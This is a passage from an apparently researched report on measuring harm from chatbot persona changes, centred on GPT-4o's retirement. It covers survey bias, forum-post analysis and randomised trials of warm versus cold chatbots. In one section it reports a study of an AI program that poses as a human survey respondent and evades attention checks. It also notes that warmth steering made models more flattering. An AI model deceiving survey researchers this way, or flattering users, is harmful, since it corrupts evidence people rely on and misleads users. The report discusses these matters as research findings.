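The formula also shows how selection affects a gap between two groups. In the survey, 55% of current users with conditions and 35% of the rest said they had lost support at a critical moment because of routing. If k was 5 in both groups, the true figures are about 20% and 10%. That halves the gap, but the odds are still 2.3 times as high in the first group, because dividing both odds by the same k doesn't change their ratio. If k differed between the groups, as it may well have here, the survey's odds ratio would differ from the true one.

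### Surveys checked against known totals

Statisticians can rarely check very large surveys against an official count, but they could for COVID-19 vaccination because health authorities count doses. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys with the official count of American adults who had received a first dose. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 answers a week, was 17 percentage points too high by May 2021. Its April estimate was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey, with about 75,000 answers a round, was 14 points too high in May. The polling company Ipsos surveyed about 1,000 people from a panel it had recruited by post from randomly chosen addresses. Its estimate was about 4 points off in May, and its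 margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 rounds.

Both large surveys invited people at random, one from active Facebook users and the other from households whose phone number or email address the Census Bureau had, so neither was strictly opt-in. Their errors came from whom they could reach, who replied and what those people said. A survey linked on a forum has the same problems and no random invitation, so there is no reason to expect it to be more accurate.

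A reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021), objects that Meng's measure doesn't help judge whether a survey is suitable for tracking trends. That is right in principle, since a constant error cancels out when one month is subtracted from another. But the Facebook survey's error grew from a few points in January to 17 in May, so the survey exaggerated the rise as well as the level. Its ranking of the states also barely agreed with the official one in March, though the agreement was fairly good by May. In India too, a survey of about 25,000 people came further from the official vaccination figures than one of about 2,700, according to *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023).

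Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, applied Meng's method to the 2024 presidential election, using a survey of 60,000 Americans. The polling company YouGov had picked them from its volunteers so that each resembled a randomly drawn adult in traits such as gender and race. Before weighting, the survey's estimates of Trump's share were off by about 13 points in a typical state, and by 12 among confirmed voters. Texas had 4,222 respondents but an effective sample of 19, and no state's effective sample was above 22. People who match on gender and race can still differ in how they vote and in whether they join a survey panel.

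An opt-in survey in Britain showed a rise in churchgoing that probably never happened. The Bible Society reported in April 2025 that monthly churchgoing in England and Wales had risen from 8% to 12% since 2018, and that young people were part of the increase. It withdrew the report in March 2026 after YouGov discovered fraudulent answers in its data, according to Research Live's *YouGov church attendance report withdrawn due to fraudulent responses*. NatCen's *No revival in sight* instead reports a decline, using the British Social Attitudes survey, which selects people at random from a list of addresses. Weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 8% of adults in 2018 to 5% in 2025, and stayed around 4% among those under 35.

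In May 2026 Courtney Kennedy, then Pew Research Center's head of survey methods, said in Pew's *Do AI and bogus respondents threaten polling’s future?* that opt-in surveys can match random samples on a question like whether adults approve of the president. But opt-in surveys do badly with young adults and rare behaviours. Serious harm from a persona change is probably rare among all users, so these surveys are likely to measure it badly.

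### Fake, repeated and AI-written answers

Rare outcomes are hard to measure partly because a few careless or dishonest respondents can outnumber the real cases. Suppose 1% of users have seen a doctor about losing a chatbot, and 5% of respondents say yes to everything. About 6% of respondents will report seeing a doctor, and most of those reports will be false.

Such people are common in paid opt-in surveys. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, asked 11,114 respondents about things that almost certainly couldn't be true of them. Six per cent said they used Fizzypress, a social network Mercer's team had made up, and 10% said they had visited the International Space Station. Eighteen per cent failed at least one of four such questions. Removing these respondents cut the share who said yes to at least 10 of 15 other questions, most likely without reading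 them, from 7% to 1%.

When Mercer also tried keeping only the respondents whose names and addresses matched a national voter file, the share of indiscriminate yes-sayers rose to 12%. People who refused to give their details were the more careful respondents, and some of the bogus ones supplied details that matched. Making users prove that they have a ChatGPT account before answering questions about their mental health would likewise drive away some of the people most worth hearing from.

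Most bogus respondents want the payment. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* reports that the psychologist Leib Litman found social networks where people trade tips on getting into surveys, and Facebook posts offering worker accounts for sale. An unpaid survey gives such respondents little reason to answer, but it has other risks. Supporters can answer twice, a campaign can urge its members to respond, and people who find attachment to a chatbot ridiculous can fill in the form as a joke. Blocking repeated internet addresses catches some duplicates but also shuts out people who share a connection.

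AI makes this kind of interference easy. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that answers surveys as an invented person. It remembers its earlier answers, makes typing errors that fit the person's education level, and usually declines tasks that would be too hard for a human. Running on o4-mini, which newer models have since surpassed, it passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks. Westwood calculated that 10 to 52 such respondents per poll could have changed which candidate led in seven national polls before the 2024 election. Those polls averaged about 1,600 responses each.

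Researchers disagree about whether this is already happening on a large scale. *Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) argues that Westwood showed a program can complete a survey when someone gives it the link, but not that one can remain undetected in a professional panel. Panels such as Prolific's track the same participants over time and look for coordinated behaviour. One of Rothschild's co-authors works for Prolific, and Rothschild has advised it. A field test that Prolific paid for flagged under 1% of about 4,800 answers from 12 companies as probably not human, compared with about 16% of 400 from Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* reports Westwood's objection that outsiders can't check Prolific's detection tool.

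The reply to Westwood is less reassuring for a survey that circulates on X than for professional panels. People can open a public link without an account history, so the simpler program is enough to submit fake responses. A small number of fakes would still have little effect on the community survey's main percentages. If 30 of the roughly 295 current users who reported harm had been invented, the share would fall from 70% to 68%, whereas a k of 2 would lower it to 54%. Fakes matter much more for the worst outcomes, because a survey may have only five or ten such cases. Organizers can protect those figures by asking people who report the worst outcomes for a follow-up conversation.

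Real people also use AI to write their answers. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open question. This doesn't prove that they used AI, though some of the answers were obviously machine-written. Some GPT-4o users rely on it to put their thoughts into words, so AI-written answers from them would be unsurprising and often not deceptive. The facts in such an answer may be true, but its eloquence is poor evidence of how strongly the person feels.

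### What weighting assumes

Weighting makes some answers count for more than others, so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and gender. If half of all users are women but women gave 80% of the answers, each woman's answer counts as 0.625 of an answer and each man's as 2.5. This removes the bias only if, among people with the same traits, those who answered resemble those who didn't. If a change harmed 20% of users in every age group, and harmed users in each group were five times as likely to respond as the others, about 56% of respondents in each group would report harm. Weighting by age would not change that figure.

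The Census Bureau's vaccine survey had this problem. People with no more than a high school education made up 14% of its respondents but 39% of adults. Weighting corrected that exactly, and the bureau also weighted by race, age, sex, state and household size, but its vaccination estimate was still 14 points too high in May. Vaccinated people were more willing to answer for reasons beyond their education and age. Meng shows that uneven weights also increase the error unless they reduce the correlation between answering and the outcome enough to compensate.

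Propensity weighting uses more traits at once. A researcher combines the volunteers with a reference sample that represents all users, and fits a model of how likely each kind of person was to volunteer. Someone whose estimated chance was 1 in 10,000 then represents 10,000 users. The model has to include everything that affects both answering and harm, and its estimates have to be accurate. If that person's real chance was 1 in 5,000, their answer gets twice the weight it should. Weighting also can't correct for the absence of people who had no chance of answering, such as those who never saw the hashtag.

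Multilevel regression with poststratification models the outcome instead. The researcher predicts harm from users' traits, using data from similar groups to inform the predictions for small ones, and then weights each group's prediction by the number of users in it. If the sample has only three women over 60 who use ChatGPT daily, ordinary weighting would rely heavily on those three, while the model also uses answers from younger women and older men, which makes estimates for small groups steadier. But the predictions still come from people who answered, so if harmed women over 60 were more likely to answer than unharmed ones, the model will overestimate harm among women over 60.

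All three methods need facts about the whole population, and a user campaign has none, because only OpenAI knows how old GPT-4o's users were or how often they wrote. Even a company with perfect records can adjust only for what it has recorded. Among users of the same age and habits, those who were harmed may still be more or less willing to answer than those who weren't. To correct for that difference by weighting, a researcher would need to know how many users were harmed, which is what the survey was meant to estimate.

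In the election survey, weights that used the actual result reduced the typical error in Trump's share from 13 points to 9, by Chooi's figures, but nobody has those weights before an election. Chooi reduced the error to 5 points by taking the average correlation between answering and supporting Trump in 2016 and putting it into Meng's identity for 2024. This worked because the correlation was similar in both years, and Chooi warns that it might differ next time. No one seems to have measured a comparable correlation for surveys of chatbot users.

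### Bounds that need no assumptions

Researchers can also calculate the range of possible results without estimating the missing answers. The share of users harmed is lowest if no non-respondent was harmed and highest if all of them were. In the community survey, about 295 of 421 current users reported harm. If there were 800,000 current users in total, as assumed, the share harmed lies between 0.04% and 99.98%.

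These worst-case bounds can look absurdly wide even for respectable polls. Chooi cites work by the economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski in which a poll's reported error of about 3% grows to about 49% once non-respondents are allowed to hold any view. The bounds show how much of a conclusion rests on data and how much on assumption. The lower bound is also useful by itself, because if the 295 reports are genuine, those people exist however they came to answer.

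The width of the bounds depends on the share of people who don't respond, which a better survey can reduce. Suppose that a lab invites 2,000 randomly chosen users and 600 answer, of whom 120 report serious harm. The bounds are 6% and 76%. The lab then picks 200 of the 1,400 silent users at random and works hard to reach them, with phone calls and payment, until 160 have answered. If 16 of these report serious harm, the rate among all the silent users lies between 8% (16 of 200) and 28% (if the 40 who still haven't answered were all harmed). Silent users make up 70% of those invited, so the overall bounds, before allowing for chance, become

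6% + 0.7 × 8% ≈ 12% and 6% + 0.7 × 28% ≈ 26%

The lab narrowed the range by questioning some of the people who had not answered the survey. Weighting could not have narrowed it this much without assumptions about those people.

### What a company can add

A user campaign can't carry out that survey because nobody outside OpenAI has a list of users from which to draw 2,000 names. The company could have listed everyone who used GPT-4o in the month before it announced the model's retirement. Making the list before the announcement matters because some people leave soon afterwards, and they may have been badly hurt or may not have cared. Each invitation can carry a single-use link, which prevents duplicate responses and keeps out people the lab didn't invite.

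Random invitation doesn't eliminate self-selection. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) reports that 86% of the panel members invited to a June 2026 survey answered it, but the response rate was 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or dropped out of it. A survey emailed by a software company could easily have a response rate that low. A neutral invitation that doesn't mention GPT-4o would make refusal less closely related to harm. Random invitation also prevents a campaign from raising the number of harmed respondents by spreading the link.

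The company also has usage records for people who don't answer the survey. It can see whether they wrote to GPT-4o every night or twice a month, whether they kept switching back to it by hand, and whether they stopped using ChatGPT after the model was retired. If 40% of nightly users respond but only 10% of occasional users do, weighting by use corrects for that difference, and these usage patterns are probably much more closely related to harm than age or gender. They still don't measure harm directly, since two people who stopped writing on 13 February may have identical records even though one found something better to do and the other can't get out of bed.

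Records also help a lab study rare harms. If a harm affects one in a thousand users, a random sample of 2,000 will include two affected people on average, and perhaps neither will reply. The lab can use its records to invite nightly users at ten times the rate of others, then give each of their answers a tenth of the weight. It doesn't have to guess how likely each user was to be invited, because it set those chances itself, but it still has to account for people who refuse.

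A random sample would also make the community's own survey more useful. Suppose both surveys asked the same question in the same week, and 13% of the random sample reported harm, compared with 70% of the volunteers. The odds of reporting harm would then be about 16 times higher among the volunteers, so k would be about 16. This figure would include the effect of any exaggeration as well as selection. Researchers could use it as a starting point for interpreting the forum's next survey and questions that only the volunteers had answered, though k will vary from one question to another.

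Users have reason to distrust a survey that OpenAI runs about its own decision, and some would not want the company to link their answers about depression to their chat history. An outside institute could hold the answers, receive only a few usage figures for each person on the list, and have the right to publish whatever it finds. It would need respondents' consent before linking their answers to those figures. For people who never reply, it could use totals, such as how many nightly users didn't answer, without knowing who they were.

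## Forum posts, hashtags and testimonies

Users began posting about the loss of GPT-4o within hours of its first removal in August 2025, four months before the community survey opened. Those posts are dated, so researchers can compare them with posts from the weeks before the removal without asking anyone to remember how they felt.

Julian De Freitas and colleagues made this comparison for two updates in a *Nature Human Behaviour* paper that Boles describes. They collected 54,861 posts from Reddit forums about Replika and ChatGPT, covering the 30 days before and after Replika removed erotic role play and GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% on the Replika forums and from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums. Users of both wrote that their chatbot was "gone" or had become "someone else". About 20% of the Replika posts expressing this kind of loss, and 15% of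 the ChatGPT ones, also used terms such as "depressed" or "suicide".

*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, an earlier working paper by De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), tested two other explanations for the change in users' posts after the update. The share of negative posts barely moved in the same weeks of 2022, which counts against a regular February dip in mood. The share also fell slightly after Replika added a feature in June 2023, which suggests that users don't complain about every update. Removing role play therefore very likely changed what people posted.

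The size of the change is less certain. The daily averages in the working paper imply that about 25% of posts were negative before the update, almost twice the 13% in the later paper, although the share rises to 38% in both. The team presumably sorted the posts differently or used other forums the second time.

### What the #keep4o posts were about

Lai and Wu studied what users wrote in protest at the loss of GPT-4o. Two researchers read every post in Lai's collection from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27% of the posts described a relationship with GPT-4o, 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks, and 6% did both. Lai also found that posts about having no choice more often used the language of rights, and argues that removing the choice helped turn private grievances into a collective protest. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and used GPT-4o mini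 to sort them by theme, reason and demand. In many posts, users went beyond asking for the model back and questioned whether the replacements were adequate and whether OpenAI had made its decisions reasonably.

These percentages don't describe GPT-4o's users in general, because someone who preferred GPT-5 had little reason to write #keep4o. They also vary by who is posting. In 150 posts from the first 48 hours, most of them from X, Naito (2025), *The GPT-4o Shock*, found expressions of attachment in 78% of the Japanese posts but only 38% of the English ones. Naito attributes the gap to culture, but it could also arise if the Japanese speakers who posted that weekend used ChatGPT for company more than the English speakers did. Naito acknowledges that selection probably affected the sample.

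Reading posts and accounts closely can still show why the same loss hurts some people more than others. In 2024, Banks studied the shutdown of Soulmate, a companion app. In Lai's summary, users who thought their companion could move to another service tried to "reincarnate" it there, while those who thought it belonged to the app mourned it as dead. If that is right, a good export tool could reduce transition harm, but mainly for users who believe the exported version is still their companion.

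### Why more distressed posts need not mean more distressed people

The people who post before an update aren't the same as those who post after it. On the Replika forums in the working paper, posts rose from 93 a day to 374. Suppose that nobody's mood changed, but unhappy users became more likely to post than before, relative to everyone else. The odds formula for surveys applies here too. The rise from 20% to 33% on the ChatGPT forums multiplies the odds of a negative post by

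(0.33/0.67) / (0.20/0.80) ≈ 2

so the whole rise would follow if unhappy users became twice as likely to post. For Replika the figure is about 4. It would be odd if nobody had become unhappier when a companion suddenly rejected them, but the percentages can't show how much of the rise came from new unhappiness and how much from people who were already unhappy and now had something to write about.

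Model changes also affect what people post about. *Large Language Lovers* (2026), which analyzes Reddit threads about AI companions, found that posts reacting to model changes rose by 0.85 standard deviations when GPT-5 came out, while posts sharing creative work fell by 0.69. When people share fewer of the songs they made with their companions, a forum looks gloomier even if its members feel the same.

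People post about what they think is worth mentioning. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (Dai, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) found that posts about programming became less common between 2022 and 2025. This is probably because using ChatGPT for code had become too ordinary to mention, or because programmers had moved to specialized forums. Similarly, a drop in grieving posts a month after an update doesn't show that people have recovered. Some will have, but others will have said all they had to say or left the forum.

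Counts of posts also don't show what share of users became ill. De Freitas and colleagues found 4 posts that mentioned mental health problems before the Replika update and 63 after it. The share of posts that mentioned them rose fivefold, from 0.13% to 0.65%. The number per day rose about twentyfold, because there were also four times as many posts per day overall. If the 63 posts came from 63 people, they made up 0.0025% of Replika's roughly 2.5 million active users, but most users never write on Reddit, so the true share who became ill could be far higher.

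Finally, automated analysis may get the meaning of a post wrong. When two of the researchers read 100 posts that their software had labelled sad, 65 explicitly expressed sadness and 40 linked it to the complete loss of the companion. They also checked 100 posts on subjects such as depression, and only 34 explicitly mentioned the writer's struggles. Posts labelled joyful also increased after the update, partly because of sarcasm. Reddit moderators had posted links to suicide prevention hotlines, and a simple word count can't distinguish a person who needs a hotline from one who is recommending it. Such errors can distort the trend as well as the level, because sarcasm and hotline links become more common in a crisis.

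A more basic problem is that small forums provide few posts. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), which compares Reddit reactions to several AI releases, had only 24 posts in its shortest window before the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, so a single post could change a result by about 4 percentage points. The reaction to GPT-5 was easier to measure, with results from roughly the first nine days correlating at 0.78 with those from the full period.

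### Following the same accounts

Researchers can prevent changes in who posts from affecting the result by following the same people over time. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, did this for people who took up Replika. They found 3,451 Reddit users who had written phrases such as "my Replika", and collected everything those users had posted on Reddit for a year before and after their first post in a Replika forum. There were three comparison groups: people who used chatbots such as ChatGPT, people who used voice assistants, and people who hadn't posted about AI assistants at all. Yuan and colleagues matched Replika users to people who had looked similar beforehand, and then calculated a difference in differences:

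effect = (Replika users after − before) − (comparison group after − before)

If the share of posts with lonely language rose from 4% to 7% among Replika users and from 4% to 5% in the comparison group, the estimated effect would be 2 percentage points. In the actual data, Replika users wrote more about relationships and expressed more grief, which the study counts partly as a benefit. But HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time* reports that Replika users' posts also showed more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than the comparison groups' posts.

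These results may not show how Replika affects people. In interviews for the same study, users often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or newly single, and matching on earlier posts can miss a breakup from the week before. Joining a Replika forum also gives people a place to write about loneliness they may have felt for years.

The study concerns starting to use a companion, not losing one, but its design would suit a persona change. Researchers could choose accounts by what they had posted before 7 August 2025, such as those of people who had named their ChatGPT and those of people who had only discussed coding. They could then compare how the two groups' posts in unrelated forums changed after that date. Choosing accounts by their earlier posts would exclude people whom the protest had drawn in, and using unrelated forums would reduce the protest's influence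 on the posts being compared.

### What makes a testimony informative

Campaigns also collect longer accounts from individuals, as do journalists. Semafor's *Chatbot lovers foreshadow AI’s new normal* describes Abbey, a 45-year-old mother who considered herself married to a ChatGPT companion and was working with a therapist to cut her time with it from 15 hours a day to eight. Her story is hard to use for only one side, because it suggests both that losing the companion would be painful and that her use of it had become a problem.

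Testimonies are worse than an opt-in survey for estimating how common harm is, because a survey at least records the people who say they are fine. Five hundred testimonies mostly show that a campaign reached 500 people who were hurt and willing to write about it.

A single testimony can still be good evidence that a change harmed someone, but some testimonies are much better than others. Dates are essential, because removing a model in August can't have caused sleep problems that began in July. Records from the time, such as a therapist's notes, a prescription, sleep-tracker data or the chat history itself, are better than memory. It also helps if the account mentions what else was going on in the person's life, even when this weakens the case. Accounts written before a hashtag spread are more valuable than later ones, which may repeat its language.

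The most convincing accounts describe a problem that goes away when the old model returns and comes back when the model is removed again. Reviewers of drug side effects look for the same pattern. OpenAI accidentally created the conditions to observe it when it took GPT-4o from paying users, restored it within days and removed it permanently six months later, in February. If someone slept badly after the first removal, recovered when the model returned and slept badly again after the second, an unrelated cause would have had to coincide with OpenAI's schedule each time.

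Even this pattern can't separate transition harm from a persona effect, because the user knew each time that the model was gone. It is also useful only for problems that come and go quickly. The few days without GPT-4o in August were too short to show whether its absence causes depression.

Routing works message by message, so it allows a finer test. A user could write down how an answer felt before asking ChatGPT which model wrote it. A few dozen such notes would be better evidence about the persona than a long essay written afterwards.

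### What posts can reveal before anyone asks

Posts are most useful for revealing effects that trials and surveys miss because nobody thought to ask about them, which doesn't require counting the people harmed. In early 2023, few researchers would have thought to ask whether people were growing attached to ChatGPT, but users mentioned it in their posts. Because they wrote these posts at the time, their later anger at OpenAI can't have influenced them. For example, someone who described ChatGPT as a therapist in the summer of 2024 wasn't trying to prevent GPT-4o's retirement, which nobody had announced yet. Reddit's users are younger and more often male than the general population, but a steady imbalance would not by itself cause a rise in such posts over time. Outsiders can also read the posts without the company's permission.

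Posts can also suggest what a company should do. Replika's users wrote that their companions had become someone else, and in March 2023 the company let those who had signed up before February return to the old version. De Freitas and colleagues then tested this remedy in imagined scenarios with 320 users of companion apps. Those who imagined that an update had made their companion cold and that they could not go back rated their expected mourning at 51 out of 100, compared with 39 for those who could go back and 8 for those who imagined no change and no such option. These ratings are only predictions, but the researchers assigned users to the scenarios at random.

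Dai and colleagues show how much forum posts could have revealed about GPT-4o. They analyzed 137,154 posts by 89,346 people on r/ChatGPT, the main Reddit forum about the product, from December 2022 to November 2025. About half of each day's posts were by people who had not posted there before, so a few very active members can't explain the trends. Posts about using ChatGPT for emotional support or therapy grew from 0.7% of the total in January 2023 to 3.0% in November 2025, and posts about attachment or companionship grew from 0.6% to a peak of 3.8% in April 2025. Both increases began around GPT-4o's release on 13 May 2024.

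The timing doesn't prove that GPT-4o was the cause. Dai and colleagues allowed a trend to change slope only at the dates of twelve major releases, so any change they found had to coincide with a release. They also point out that ChatGPT had gained a memory of past conversations in April 2024.

Their monitoring method, PuLSE, is meant to detect such a rise while it is happening. A program is first trained to describe posts by 64 recurring features, such as a mention of therapy. It is retrained whenever those features stop fitting new posts well, which happened only three times in three years. A person then chooses which features to watch, and the method tests every day whether posts with each chosen feature have become more than 5% more common than they used to be.

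Checking every day creates a risk of false alarms. An ordinary test with a 5% error rate, repeated weekly on new data for a year, has a 93% chance of raising at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95⁵²). PuLSE instead uses tests that remain valid however often someone looks at them. A simple test of this kind works like a bet. The bettor starts with 1 unit and stakes part of it each day on the feature being more common than the limit:

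new stake = old stake × [1 + λ × (today's share − 1.05 × earlier average)]

Here λ is the size of the bet, which the bettor must set before seeing the day's posts. If the feature hasn't become more common than the limit allows, the bet loses money or breaks even on average, so an alarm set to sound when the bettor reaches 10 units has at most a 10% chance of ever sounding, even if the monitoring never stops. Watching ten features with the same overall risk of a false alarm means raising the threshold for each to 100 units. In the r/ChatGPT data, watching more features typically delayed the alarms by only a few weeks.

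PuLSE, run on the old posts in order, raised an alarm about therapy on 29 October 2024, before the public argument over GPT-4o's flattery began the following April. But Dai and colleagues already knew which feature to watch when they ran the test. Posts expressing gratitude to ChatGPT would have set off an alarm at about the same time, and it isn't obvious that anyone would have cared. A broader feature covering medical and psychological advice would have given a later warning, and the features PuLSE had learned by March 2023 gave none.

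The guarantee also covers only false alarms caused by chance. A policy change on r/ChatGPT in mid-2024 probably reduced posts sharing users' own projects. If a change like that removed a fifth of all posts, every other topic's share would rise by a quarter, enough to set off an alarm even if people used ChatGPT exactly as before. That would not explain why posts about therapy more than quadrupled, but someone has to check for such causes whenever there is an alarm.

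OpenAI recognized the issue earlier than the dates suggest. Dai and colleagues write that the alarm came months before the company publicly acknowledged the impact, but they also note that OpenAI's August 2024 safety document on GPT-4o had a section on emotional reliance. A year later its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had been tracking the issue "for the past year or so". In October 2024, the posts could have added public evidence that this kind of use was growing.

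Forum posts might also have helped OpenAI predict the reaction to GPT-5. In the week after the launch, 1,332 posts on r/ChatGPT complained about the new model, the loss of GPT-4o or missing conversations. At least 30% of these involved emotional engagement, though OpenAI classed only 1.9% of ChatGPT messages as companionship or social-emotional. A use can therefore make up a tiny share of messages but a large share of the complaints when it is disrupted, although the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure harm, because they count different things. Posts about companionship were also more than six times as likely as those about therapy to mention a recent decline in quality, which suggests that a lab should look first at companionship when it changes a persona.

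### Did the newer models lose their empathy?

Many posts claim that GPT-4o was warm and its successors are cold, which researchers can test without surveying users. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) gave three OpenAI models the same 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and romantic attachment to the chatbot. Each model went through every script five times, and an AI judge scored each model's 700 answers from 1 to 10 on several scales.

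| Average score | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

Keeman and Keeman conclude that empathy did not change and that users had mistaken a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. When a minor in one script began to disclose self-harm, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for noticing the crisis, while GPT-5-mini never scored below 7.8. In the conversations about panic attacks, GPT-4o scored higher for avoiding unsafe advice, by 9.68 to 7.64. Users are unlikely to notice either difference in their own chats.

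The conclusion about empathy is much weaker. The study tested GPT-5-mini, not the full GPT-5 that replaced GPT-4o for most people. Every model had instructions to "be warm", which could hide the difference that users complained about. All three models had a median empathy score of 9 out of 10, which left little room for one to score higher than the others. The conversations were ten messages long, and the scripted user said the same things whatever the model replied, whereas many protesters had months of shared history and jokes. The study does suggest that a newer model, when asked to be warm, can produce answers that an AI judge scores as high on empathy as GPT-4o's. That would be useful to a lab that wants to keep GPT-4o's warmth without its missed crises.

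OpenAI has partly conceded that people preferred GPT-4o's manner. According to Semafor, the company said it had used feedback about GPT-4o's "warmth" in designing newer models. Some users told Semafor that the new models still don't communicate in the same way.

A blind comparison would test that more directly. A long-time user would send the same message to both models, read the two answers without labels, and say which came from GPT-4o and which they preferred. Someone guessing would have about a 2% chance of being right at least 15 times out of 20. If most devoted users did no better than chance, the difference they felt probably came from knowing that the model had changed, or from lost memories and settings. If they could identify GPT-4o but liked both answers equally, the persona had changed without becoming worse for them. The test would not measure transition harm. It should include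 long conversations, since a difference that users miss in one answer may be obvious after an hour.

Outsiders can no longer run this test on the model that users lost. OpenAI kept updating GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and Wu notes that the company removed the matching version from its API on 17 February 2026, four days after the retirement. The newest fixed version of GPT-4o that developers could still use when Wu was writing dates from November 2024. To compare later models with the persona that people protested about, researchers would need OpenAI to run the old version again or give them access to it.

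## Randomised trials of warmer and colder chatbots

Researchers who can't access the GPT-4o that users lost can build warm and cold chatbots themselves and randomly assign people to them. If one group is doing better a month later, differences in who chooses a warm chatbot or who is willing to join a protest can't explain the result.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed trial of this kind. The researchers paid 2,026 British adults, chosen to match the census on age, gender and ethnicity, to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They randomly varied how warm the chatbot was, whether people discussed personal problems or UK politics, and whether the chatbot had access to summaries of earlier conversations. In a separate study, 1,506 people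 from the same recruitment pool talked to one of the chatbots in a single session and answered questions about their wellbeing a month later.

### Setting warmth by number

The simplest way to make a chatbot warmer is to instruct it to be warm, but users can undo this by asking it to stop. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector instead. As a language model processes text, each of its layers passes long lists of numbers, called activations, to the next. A steering vector v is a fixed list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

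new activations = old activations + λ × v

To find v, the team collected pairs of replies to the same message. One reply in each pair joked, claimed feelings or took a personal interest in the user, and the other was businesslike. A training program adjusted v until adding it made the friendly reply more likely and subtracting it made the businesslike one more likely. The number λ sets how strongly v is applied. The trial used five versions of Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, from the coldest (λ = −1) through the unaltered model (λ = 0) to the warmest (λ = 1).

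The team also tested how chatbots responded when simulated users asked them to behave less like a friend. The warmth of models that were only following instructions fell by about 4 points on a ten-point scale, while that of strongly steered versions changed by less than 0.25 points. The unaltered model changed as easily in response to these requests as the instructed ones, so the main results compare the two warm versions with the two cold ones.

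The vector that made the model warmer also made it more flattering, raising its score on a standard test of flattery from 37% at λ = −1.5 to 89% at λ = 1.5. A lab therefore can't use the trial to predict what would happen if it kept a persona's warmth and removed its flattery. The gap between the warm and cold versions is also probably wider than in most real persona changes. When the team graded 100 commercial and open models on the same scale, the typical 2025 release scored about λ = 0.3.

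### Liking less and wanting more

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was, first session (0–100) | +11 |
| How engaging it was, twentieth session (0–100) | +4 |
| How helpful it was, whole month (0–100) | +0.2, no clear difference |
| Feeling understood by it (0–100) | +10.3 |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
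| Momentary mood after a conversation (0–100) | +2.9 |
| Emotional health after four weeks | −0.02 sd |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.05 sd |

The warm versions lost most of their lead in engagingness because people tired of them and grew to like the cold ones. A company that picks a persona by asking people to rate single conversations would therefore overestimate how much users will enjoy it a month later. People most liked, and became most attached to, the moderately warm version (λ = 0.5) rather than the warmest.

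The emotional health measure combines answers about depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, and the social health measure combines loneliness and contact with other people. The 95% interval for emotional health runs from −0.10 to +0.06 sd, so a large average effect is very unlikely. The result is still compatible with a severe effect on a few users, because a fall to near despair in 2% of users would lower the average by only about 0.04 sd.

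The topic of conversation mattered slightly more than the persona. People who discussed personal problems ended the month 0.09 sd lower in emotional health than those who debated politics. Kirk and colleagues suggest that the emotional conversations did no direct harm but took the place of something more useful, because those participants ended level with people who had talked to the chatbot only once, while the political group ended 0.16 sd higher. However, participants weren't randomly assigned between the two studies, and people willing to do twenty sessions may differ from people who signed up for one. Having to pick a personal problem to discuss every day may also keep it on a person's mind when they fill in a questionnaire about their mood.

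The finding that has most bearing on GPT-4o is about attachment. Kirk and colleagues borrow a distinction from addiction research between liking something and wanting it. They fitted a trend line to each participant's ratings of the chatbot and another to their weekly sadness at finishing. In 23% of participants, liking fell while sadness rose, a pattern the team calls a signal of dependency. It was more common with the warm versions, and the team expresses the difference as a number needed to harm, the number of people who must have the warm version for one extra person to show the pattern:

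number needed to harm = 1 / (share with warm version − share with cold version) = 20

The difference is 5 percentage points, roughly 26% against 21%. It is 12 points between people who discussed personal problems with a warm version and those who discussed politics with a cold one.

"Harm" is a strong word for this pattern, which depends only on whether two lines slope up or down, however gently. The sadness line comes from one question asked four times, and the analysis was exploratory. It would be wrong to multiply 5% by the number of GPT-4o users and conclude that tens of thousands had become addicted.

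Still, the sadness is some evidence of transition harm, because it increased mainly in the last week, when participants were about to lose the chatbot. At the end, the team let them say goodbye to it for no extra pay, and 44% did, compared with 28% in the single-session study. Warmth therefore seems to make a persona harder to lose, even after a few hours of use. How long the sadness lasted is unknown, because the trial didn't follow participants after they lost the chatbot.

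### The OpenAI–MIT trial

Earlier in 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab ran the trial that Duchesne and Xu criticised for lacking a baseline from before people used AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to use GPT-4o for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking (text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice) with three kinds of topic (personal, non-personal or free choice).

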